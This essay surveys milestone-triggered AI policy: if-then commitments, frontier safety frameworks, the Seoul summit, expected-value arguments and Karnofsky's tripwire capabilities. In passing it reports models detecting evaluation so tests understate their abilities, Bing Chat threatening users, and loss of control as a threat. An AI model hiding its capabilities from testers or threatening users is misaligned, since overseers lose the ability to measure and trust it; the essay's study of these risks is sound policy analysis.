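# Tying AI policy to technical milestones set in advance

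## What it means to tie policy to a technical milestone

Tying AI policy to a technical milestone means deciding in advance what a company or government will do once AI systems reach a specified level of ability, then testing new systems to see whether they have reached it. The milestone might be a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or one that can do most of the research behind its own successor. The policy can be set without knowing when, or whether, either will arrive. The best-known form is the if-then commitment, which requires certain protections to be in place if a model has a certain capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, treats such commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. In its example, a developer finds that its model can meaningfully help novices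 create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, and responds with tighter security, limits on the model's release and real-time monitoring.

Biology gives a first illustration. During 2023 politicians and the heads of AI companies warned that AI could put biological weapons within reach of many more people, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, examined those warnings in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024). CNAS judged that AI had so far changed biological risk only marginally, which was a verdict on the models of that year. As for the years ahead, it called predicting exactly how and when catastrophic risks would develop "a fool's errand", because progress in both AI and biotechnology is so uncertain. So it left the date alone and listed four capabilities to watch:

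- how well general-purpose AI models can give experimental instructions for advanced biological work
- how far automation and cloud labs, which run experiments for paying customers, reduce the need for hands-on skill
- research into why some people's genes make them more susceptible to an infectious disease
- progress in engineering viruses precisely

Several of CNAS's recommendations apply immediately, including stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order. CNAS also wants the government to consider a long-term licensing regime for a narrow set of biological design tools (AI programs that help scientists design biological molecules), but only if potentially catastrophic capabilities "begin to materialize".

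### The technology in brief

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Policy writers often include danger in the definition. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

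A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its output. Anyone who obtains a copy of the finished weights can run the model on their own machines. They can also undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, as Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. This is why many protections aim to prevent theft of the weights, and why a developer that publishes them cannot take them back.

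Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Officials can count it before anyone knows what the model can do. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling AI Safely*, suggested the same figure as an interim test of which companies need a safety framework. The Federation also thought that smaller models might well be more capable than larger ones. Compute therefore identifies models worth testing but doesn't show what they can do.

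Finding out whether a model has a particular capability takes a capability evaluation, which can range from a set of biology questions to a trial in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) points out that these tests can show that a dangerous capability is present but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further tuning.

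Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how customers use it, and securing its weights.

### The six parts

The full approach has six parts, and an example shows how they fit together. Suppose a government worries that an AI model could one day break into a power grid's control system without human help.

1. The milestone is the described state of the technology: here, a model that can take over the controls of a working grid unaided.
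2. The government needs a way of measuring how close models are. Nobody can test this on a live grid, so engineers build twenty imitation grid networks, with weaker defences than real ones, and count how many of them each new model gets into.
3. The trigger is the reading at which the government acts. It settles on five networks out of twenty. A model that manages five easy networks probably cannot take over a real grid yet, and the government wants that gap, the buffer, so that it has time to act.
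4. The policy step is what happens next. The developer may offer the model's hacking abilities only to vetted grid operators and security firms, and it must protect the weights against theft by criminals and foreign states.
5. Someone has to take the step. The law names the head of one agency, who has ten days from the test result to issue the order.
6. A rule for revision covers the whole scheme. The agency reviews the tests, the trigger and the step every year, and immediately if a model jumps from two networks to fifteen.

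Most of this approach predates the AI debate. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2014) describes it for public planning in general. Planners choose signposts to monitor and set triggers, the critical levels of those signposts. Before the plan starts, they prepare their responses by carrying out studies, drawing up engineering designs, and securing political and financial support, then hold these in reserve in case a trigger event occurs. If events overturn the assumptions behind the plan, they reassess it. Flood planning also uses a buffer. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), which deals with New Zealand, the trigger starts a change of course before flooding reaches the harmful threshold, and an earlier signal warns that the trigger is approaching.

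AI policy proposals often don't specify how to tell whether a milestone has been reached, or who decides. CNAS's licensing proposal ties a policy step to the point when dangerous capabilities begin to materialize, but its executive summary doesn't say what test result would show this or which office would decide. OpenAI's first safety framework was also unclear about how to judge a milestone. One of its thresholds was a model that gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training who wants to create a weapon, and the Federation of American Scientists objected that reasonable people would disagree about what that looks like. Companies have done better at saying who decides. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) credits the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers and named decision bodies.

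### Four policies that differ from it

One alternative is to put every safeguard on every advanced model now, which requires no tests or trigger. Walker discusses this as planning for the worst possible case, and expects such plans to be very costly and still vulnerable to surprises. A milestone policy can also include immediate action, since it postpones only the steps that depend on the milestone. CNAS, for example, wanted better DNA screening straight away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends a similar division, with capability demonstrations informing security and safety policy, and support for research, infrastructure and talent continuing regardless of beliefs about timing.

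A policy triggered by harm takes effect only after the damage is done, when the evidence is much better. For some risks this is a sensible choice. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer concedes that risks that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, in which case governments and companies do best to notice them and react. He intends if-then commitments mainly for cases where prevention is feasible and the danger comes from a small number of separate catastrophes.

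A rule that takes effect on a calendar date gives companies certainty and needs no measurement, but choosing the date requires a forecast. If the technology moves faster than expected, the rule comes late, and if it moves more slowly, companies pay for protections against risks that do not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues want strict requirements to take effect automatically if AI advances rapidly and to relax if progress slows.

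Monitoring AI capabilities without committing to any action in advance is the policy most easily confused with the milestone approach, because the measurements can be identical. For example, an agency might test each new model and publish the scores, but if the scores jump, policymakers still have to start debating how to respond. Much of CNAS's watch list is close to this. The executive summary recommends that experts and policymakers follow all four capabilities, but it makes only one future step, the licensing of design tools, conditional on what they see.

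### From Dutch airports to AI companies

In the 1990s the Dutch government sought advice on the future of its civil aviation from the research institute RAND Europe. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) describes a process for making policy when the future is unclear. Officials separate the actions to take now from those that can wait until they know more. They choose signposts to monitor and triggers for their contingency plans, and they set limits beyond which they must rethink the policy. Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) brought the idea to a wider readership in the *European Journal of Operational Research*. They argued that there may be no fixed policy that does well in every plausible future, but that new information will probably resolve the uncertainties over time, so a policy should provide for learning from the outset. Walker wrote in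 2014 that the approach had become the cornerstone of Dutch climate adaptation in water management.

AI companies adopted a similar structure in 2023. Anthropic published its policy that September with help from ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. The UK government described the practice that same year in a paper on emerging safety processes. Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular measures at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those measures were not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three of the early policies, finds evaluations and conditions for halting in all of them, but only an intention to explore outside oversight.

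In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues also asked governments for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". They saw company commitments as a stopgap until regulations were complete.

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies made such commitments together. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sets out the terms. Each company that had not yet published a safety framework would do so, and the companies would set their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The frameworks would state when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company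 reduced it. In the extreme case, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The full text, which Karnofsky reproduces in part, also commits them to monitoring how close a model is to a threshold, explaining how they chose the threshold, and taking input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate.

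All of this was voluntary. Governments took on a looser task. As the summit closed, the UK government announced that 27 nations would work together on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. More organisations joined the company commitments later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists additions as late as February 2025.

Karnofsky's September 2024 primer presented the approach under the name "if-then commitments". He credits the term to an earlier paper, and Bengio and colleagues had used it before him. His main example was an AI model that can act as an expert adviser to a would-be weapons maker. He described work on such commitments as "experimenting and prototyping".

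*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses these prototypes, the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit, and finds many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54% in this assessment, three times the median. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* faults the frameworks because each company's triggers concern only its own models and response, and no comparable triggers exist for situations in which several companies and governments would have to act together.

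During 2026, more of the work turned to what governments should prepare. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked for the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, which is the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, later published recommendations to the US government on the subject. The economics blog Noahpinion carried a shorter account in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If pacing becomes necessary, the plan is to specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers exceed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP thinks this will be impossible without preparation now.

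Other proposals from 2026 put less weight on the milestone and more on governments' ability to respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* treats evaluations as tripwires rather than forecasts. The main task it sets is to identify which response capabilities a government would need across many different futures, which it argues is tractable, whereas accurately assessing and comparing the risks is not. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* considers the case in which AI systems doing AI research produce better AI researchers, and progress becomes extremely fast. It recommends that governments maintain emergency plans for several such scenarios, including a loss of control over AI systems.

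By late November, California and Congress were considering proposals for emergency shutdown powers, none of them yet law. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, Bureau of AI complains that parts of the scheme are missing: what evidence would set off a shutdown, who would have the authority to order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The federal government has yet to settle its own role. According to Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend one, reportedly including how Washington should respond to AI incidents.

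## The argument for deciding before the evidence is in

Governments usually regulate a danger after it has hurt people. The argument for deciding earlier about AI, and for making the decision conditional on a milestone, has five premises:

1. The harm may be too large to learn from.
2. Taking every precaution now is costly, and the precautions may miss the real danger.
3. Measurable signs will appear before the harm does.
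4. Making policy takes longer than the gap between the sign and the harm.
5. People who disagree about where AI is heading can still agree on a conditional rule.

If the harm were small, governments could wait for it and learn from it. They could take every precaution today if precautions were well targeted and imposed little burden. Without warning signs, governments would have nothing to tie a policy to, and if legislatures acted quickly, they wouldn't need to write the policy before a sign appeared. The premise about disagreement explains how a conditional rule might win enough support to pass.

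### Harm that is too large to learn from

A run of successes is weak evidence of safety when a single failure would be catastrophic. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists that record among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings.

For the AI risks that worry people most, waiting for direct evidence means waiting for the catastrophe. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared this with nuclear winter, which nobody wants to learn about first-hand. Policymakers then have to rely on prediction, which can be good evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, points out that people can know a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without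 watching one explode. Forecasts about AI are far less settled than nuclear physics, so the report's example of climate modeling is a closer comparison. Energy companies built climate models between the 1960s and the 1980s, and ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

This premise covers only some of what people fear from AI. Governments can regulate scams, for example, on the existing record. The California report separates risks with an established record of harm, such as scams, biased decisions, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent, from risks with partial but growing evidence. The latter include AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Looking at the same partial evidence, some experts think these dangers are decades away,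 while others think society-wide harm could come within months.

The evidence for large-scale job loss is also only partial, but job loss would show up in wage and employment figures as it happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore recommends tying labour policy to measured economic effects instead of forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

### The price of acting in full now

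Acting in full now would mean something like the programme in *Taking control* (2023). Governments would prohibit any AI system that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations. That is roughly the size of ChatGPT, by the paper's comparison, and a hundredth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order of the same month. A multinational institution would enforce the cap. Companies with systems below the cap but above a lower limit would have to provide affirmative evidence that those systems were safe.

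This argument is a strong version of the precautionary principle, the idea that policy should guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject the strictest version, which forbids any activity until its promoter proves it harmless, because regulation can do more harm than the danger it targets. They have few objections to the European Union's milder version, which weighs the downsides of regulating against the downsides of failing to regulate.

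The most important version of the argument here concerns extinction: if a loss is in effect infinite, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this logic but doubt that it settles anything about AI, since a powerful system might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. This is a guess about how other governments would behave, and a verified international agreement might change their behavior.

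Precautions can also fail to cover the technology that ends up mattering. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock's more recent example is SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have taken a new bill. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

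In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes the same problem inside Anthropic, the company he runs. He writes that when a developer fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, items that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. The 95% is an insider's impression that no one has measured, but he says Anthropic has run into the problem several times.

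These examples also count against conditional rules, because a trigger or safeguard written today can be as poorly targeted as a statute written today. Under a conditional rule, though, a mistake in the safeguard does little harm until the trigger is met, which leaves time to correct it. A badly chosen trigger is more dangerous, because officials may wrongly believe they have a warning system.

Taking full action now also has a political downside. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* comes from a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. It takes extreme risks seriously but warns that a government with badly designed powers over AI research could slow down every company except the one it favoured.

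### Signs before the harm

We can expect some warning of certain dangerous capabilities because a model must first acquire the skills they depend on. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) calls these skills "precursory capabilities" and proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of them. If a model can't do the dangerous thing without a certain skill, it must acquire that skill no later than the dangerous capability. But analysts may have identified the wrong skill, or the interval may be too short to use.

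*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says the growing automation of AI research is "unlikely to catch developers off guard". Developers can track how much code AI agents write, whether the agents can finish tasks that take human researchers weeks, and how useful technical staff find them. Anthropic has since published figures of this kind, and they show rapid change. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in the roughly six months to August 2026.

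Three companies gave warnings about other dangers in the first half of 2025, which the California report collects:

- In February Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stricter safeguards it reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic training to make weapons of mass destruction. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
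- In April OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a revision in the following months might reach the critical level itself.

All of these came before any catastrophe, as the premise requires. But in each case a company was describing its own product, and Anthropic's warning came only three months before the safeguards.

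Outsiders know less than developers about the newest systems, because developers use them internally first. Much of AI research could therefore become automated without anyone outside the company seeing it. Tests may also mislead developers. The California report cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, which could make a test understate what they would do in ordinary use. The premise looks fairly safe for a developer that is searching hard, but much less safe for a government that relies on the developer's reports.

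### Policy that moves more slowly than AI

Transformer warned that legislators may be too late if they wait for a tripwire and then need another 24 months. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act. Winter and Bullock point out that, besides passing a law, a government must recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design powers that courts will uphold, which also takes years. Anthropic responded within three months in 2025, but it had published a policy in advance and did not need a vote.

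The time between a warning sign and the harm will differ by field. In computer security, defenders can also use AI, and both sides may speed up together. Defending is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each recipient.

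The early internet is the California report's main example of a government that failed to act in time. By 1976 researchers were writing about weak security, and one article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974 with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program that he meant only to count the machines on the network, but it compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained, and by the early 2000s they were effectively permanent. Officials had plenty of warnings but had never decided what a warning would require them to do. They had decades to act, so slow drafting can't explain the failure.

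In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Anthropic reported this ability, but Winter and Bullock observe that a developer could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning. Amodei thinks the official response to AI in general is at least a year late.

Nobody knows how long the gap will be in the next case. If AI progress slows, legislators will have time to deliberate after the sign appears. If the gap shrinks to weeks, a rule won't help unless the agency, its staff and its tests already exist. So this premise supports building institutions now at least as strongly as it supports writing triggers now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defends the expense on the grounds that building a testing system too early is a far smaller mistake than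 meeting a dangerous capability unprepared.

### Two officials who disagree

Suppose a safeguard costs 10, in whatever unit a government uses, and monitoring for the milestone costs 0.5. If the milestone arrives, a safeguard already in place prevents harm worth 100. One official thinks the milestone has a 5% chance of arriving, while another puts the chance at 60%.

If the government acts now, it pays 10 whatever happens. The sceptical official expects a benefit of 0.05 × 100 = 5, for a net loss of 5. The worried official expects 0.60 × 100 = 60, for a net gain of 50.

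Under a conditional rule, the government always pays 0.5 for monitoring but pays for the safeguard only if the milestone is reached. In that case, the safeguard's net gain is 100 − 10 = 90. After monitoring costs, the sceptic expects a gain of 0.05 × 90 − 0.5 = 4, and the worried official expects 0.60 × 90 − 0.5 = 53.5.

| Policy | Official who expects 5% | Official who expects 60% |
|---|---|---|
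| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | −5 | +50 |
| Conditional rule | +4 | +53.5 |

Both officials rank the conditional rule first, so neither has to persuade the other about the future. At the same costs, it is also the best choice for anyone else who puts the chance between about 0.6% and 95%. Below that range, monitoring isn't worth the money, and above it the government is so likely to need the safeguard that waiting saves almost nothing.

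So far we have assumed that the trigger works perfectly. Let *q* be the probability that, if the milestone arrives, officials notice and get the safeguard working in time. The conditional rule is then worth 0.60 × *q* × 90 − 0.5 to the worried official, or 54*q* − 0.5, while acting now is still worth 50. The two are equal when *q* is 50.5 ÷ 54, or about 0.94, and below that she prefers to act now. The sceptic prefers the rule to doing nothing as long as *q* is above 0.11, so he would accept a trigger that failed most of the time. The worried official would therefore abandon the compromise first, and keeping her support depends on detecting the milestone reliably.

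It also becomes more fragile as the potential harm grows. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the worried official accepts only a trigger that works more than 99% of the time. Even the sceptic now gains 40 from acting immediately, and prefers the conditional rule only if *q* is above 0.82. The size of the possible catastrophe is the main reason for deciding in advance, but it is also a reason not to rely on a trigger that might fail.

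A false alarm would cost the government 10 for nothing. The officials in this example disagree only about probability, but opponents in real disputes also argue over how bad the harm would be, what the safeguard would cost and whether it would work.

### The academics' blueprint and the California report

In September 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, seventeen academics, including Bommasani and Arora, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They ask that any "highly committal policy" meet a "high evidentiary standard", because a law passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. But they expect much riskier models in the near future, and they want an early-warning system as soon as possible, with laboratory tests before release and reports of misuse afterwards.

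Their main proposal is a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific model capability or demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. If dangerous capabilities never appear, no restriction takes effect. They hope that experts who can't agree on how far AI raises the chance of a large cyberattack could still agree on what to do if it does. Governments already use rules of this sort in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. Transformer noted that the blueprint closely resembles the if-then commitments of AI companies, and called the approach "worldview-agnostic".

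The list of authors is some evidence for this. Dawn Song had already signed the *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues, which warned of extreme risks. Arvind Narayanan co-wrote a book that calls estimates of the probability of risk from human-level AI "not meaningful". Both co-wrote the blueprint. But agreeing that a blueprint should exist is much easier than agreeing on its first entry, and the paper doesn't propose one.

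The paper also uses the word "milestone", in a way that invites confusion. It lists four:

- a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm
- research on marginal risk for each of them, meaning the risk that AI adds to existing technologies such as search engines
- a taxonomy of possible policy interventions
- the blueprint itself

These are research tasks, like the milestones in a project plan. None describes a state of AI technology, and finishing one wouldn't oblige a government to do anything. Only the finished blueprint would contain triggers. Casper and colleagues call the four tasks "unworkably vague" and say that a database, the AI Risk Repository, had arguably completed the first before the paper came out.

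The California report followed in June 2025, with Rishi Bommasani again a lead writer and several of the same academics involved. It takes no side on any bill, but it broadens what counts as evidence to include historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, as well as records of actual harm. This standard is easier to meet than the one the 2024 paper seemed to set, because a government could meet it before anyone was hurt.

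According to the report, inaction now will be extremely harmful if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, which it treats as uncertain. It also recommends that policymakers be able to change a threshold's value or replace the measure as AI develops. Most of the thresholds it discusses determine which companies must disclose information, undergo outside assessment or report incidents. The report offers principles for policy, so there was still no plan for which conditions should lead to which responses.

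### Waiting, starting with transparency, or acting now

Some people think governments should wait. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, would keep existing regulation until researchers understand the marginal risks of AI. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce the laws they already have and encourage voluntary standards.

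Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this. They blame overregulation of nuclear power for air pollution that has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people, and they think America's hands-off treatment of the early internet has worked out well. The California report draws nearly the opposite lesson from the internet, but it is concerned with security rather than innovation. Winter and Bullock reply that Thierer tacitly assumes AI will never become very powerful. Nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, they argue, and if AI becomes comparably important to the military, governments will intervene. An unprepared government is likely to do so clumsily and harshly.

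Casper and colleagues worry instead that a demand for more evidence can go on forever. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The exercise shows that industries have abused the argument for waiting, but the argument could still be right about AI, where much of the evidence really is partial.

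Casper and colleagues' point about who produces the evidence is harder to answer. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. They also found that five of the 2024 paper's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to AI or technology businesses. A note added that October acknowledged unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

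They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. They accept that poor understanding of AI can justify postponing substantive regulation, but argue that it makes process regulation more urgent, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, and in February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed transparency laws.

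A milestone policy can use this division directly, with process rules providing the monitoring and substantive rules taking effect only once the trigger is met. It also makes endless delay harder, provided that the trigger specifies how much evidence is enough. The 2024 paper sets no such figure for its "high evidentiary standard", so opponents of a rule could keep demanding more evidence.

Amodei defends a period of waiting on narrower grounds. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape human control, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then could easily have failed to address the real danger. So the company supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, and planned to use the evidence to design more precise rules later.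 By June 2026 he thought that "the risks are clearly here". He now wants mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model's release.

His account contains evidence both for and against drafting rules early. The first danger to arrive was hacking, which was not one of the two he recalls foreseeing, and this supports his doubts about doing so. But Anthropic in effect followed a conditional rule, with transparency first and binding law once the danger became clear, and nobody had written down the condition. By his own estimate, governments are now at least a year behind. He does not specify the next condition either. He writes that AI may soon call for much tougher measures, but "I don't think we should get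 ahead of ourselves".

Transformer preferred a middle course, close to what SB 1047 would have done, in which the law would require companies to write and keep if-then commitments but leave the content to be settled as knowledge improves. This would make the commitments legally binding without writing a fixed list of dangers into law. It would also leave the choice of trigger largely to the companies.

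The opposite objection is that the danger is already close enough to justify full action today. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives this some support, citing tentative projections that AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028 and warning that the opportunity to act may be lost once AI-driven progress accelerates sharply. In the example of the two officials, anyone who puts the chance of the milestone above 95% should act now, and so should anyone who is worried and doubts that the trigger will work. A conditional rule also requires action now where its condition has already been met, as Amodei believes it has for hacking.

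For dangers that have not yet arrived, even this paper mostly recommends preparation. It proposes reporting from companies, tools for verifying international agreements and the ability to pause particular research workloads. Stronger measures would be held ready until evidence justifies them. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock saw no realistic chance that America or Europe would soon ban frontier development, so they argue that even people who want a ban should support building the capacity to regulate.

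One argument for acting now doesn't depend on forecasts. *Taking control* quotes Bengio and Privitera, who argue that, whatever the timing, unelected technology executives should not decide whether and how anyone builds powerful AI. A milestone policy meets this objection only if a public authority sets the milestones and can enforce the measures they trigger.

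## What can serve as a milestone

A government can attach a policy step to a skill that AI models acquire, the computation that goes into training them, an estimated probability of disaster, or an accident that has already happened. Some of these work much better than others. A good milestone passes five tests:

1. People can describe how AI at that level would lead to serious harm.
2. A test or a record can show whether AI has reached it.
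3. It comes early enough for the policy step to prevent the harm.
4. A company cannot change the reading without changing the danger.
5. The developer, the regulator and a court would all understand it in the same way.

Capabilities have the clearest link to harm, and compute is the easiest to observe, but neither passes all five.

### A model that can advise a weapons maker

In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Holden Karnofsky defines one capability milestone as an AI model that can interactively advise a malicious actor to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In his notes, he suggests that the person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%.

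Each clause narrows the milestone:

- *Interactively advise* excludes a model that can only recite textbook facts. The model has to help as the work goes wrong, for instance by looking at a photo of the project and diagnosing the problem.
- *No deep expertise* identifies the people whose abilities the model would raise. A weapons scientist can already do the work, but there are few of them, and fewer still who would want to.
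- *$50,000 and six months* excludes governments and rich organisations, which could hire experts instead. It also gives anyone designing a test a budget and a deadline.
- *More than 10%* makes success the measure, rather than how helpful the advice seems. A model whose advice fails four times out of five still counts.
- *Producing and releasing* covers the whole job. If a model can help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it, it falls short.
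- *Catastrophically damaging* excludes a poisoning with a handful of victims. Karnofsky leaves the exact level open but offers Covid-19 as a reference point, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024.

The 10% figure also lets researchers work out how large a trial they need. They can give volunteers a harmless task about as difficult as building a real weapon, such as working with a pathogen that does not spread between people. Suppose 29 volunteers attempt it with the model's help and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of this would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the rate was lower. At $50,000 each, the volunteers would cost up to $1.45 million.

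The definition does not include how well the same person would do without AI. If someone already had an 11% chance with a search engine and a textbook, a useless model might seem to qualify. Karnofsky's ideal experiment addresses this with a control group that works without the model.

The milestone needs to be precise because the policy it triggers is severe. A developer could offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that could not do both should not even keep the model.

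This milestone easily passes the test of harm, and once the figures are filled in, most readers would understand it the same way. It does worse on the others. Researchers can observe it only through substitutes for the real task, and full trials are so slow and expensive that most developers use much easier tests. A model that has reached the milestone is already dangerous, so the trigger has to come earlier. A developer could also keep the score low by testing half-heartedly, so Karnofsky wants experienced researchers to have enough time to get the best performance they can from the model.

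### Six candidates

Three months later, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six capabilities that might justify commitments in advance.

| Capability | Why it could be dangerous |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could attempt an attack, with damage plausibly in the trillions of dollars |
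| Raising the weapons programmes of several moderately resourced states to the level of a top team of experts in 2023 | More states could develop such weapons in secret, making war or an accidental release more likely |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's remote hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | It could attack power and water plants, or steal classified information and AI weights |
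| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities | Defenders might be unable to repair software fast enough |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically more effective per dollar | It could distort elections and make it easier to turn wealth into political power |
| Doing all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress in some other way | Other dangers could arrive before anyone had safeguards for them |

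The last of these uses the progress of 2022 to 2024 as its baseline. Karnofsky estimates that each leading team had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers, and that AI able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more.

He began with four areas that cover nearly all earlier proposals: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, persuasion, and AI that works autonomously. He talked to company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes, and specialists in these dangers. He and his collaborators then roughly estimated the damage each threat could do, with and without strong safeguards, and rewrote the definitions several times in response to comments.

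To make the list, a capability had to fit a plausible account of how harm would occur. It also had to carry either a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Fraud, for example, can fail the damage criterion because early cases would probably lead banks to improve their defences before losses grew too large.

Karnofsky also looked for dangers that need difficult safeguards, because if an easy precaution is enough, a company can take it as soon as the risk becomes plausible. He preferred capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, so he concentrated on things that some humans can already do through a computer.

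His remaining criterion is that the definition should help researchers design what he calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test they could practically run within about a year. For persuasion, experts would use AI to try to change votes more cheaply than television advertising or canvassing can, then check in a randomised experiment whether they had succeeded. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but researchers would have no harder practical test to show this, so Karnofsky thinks companies should arguably act as if the danger were present.

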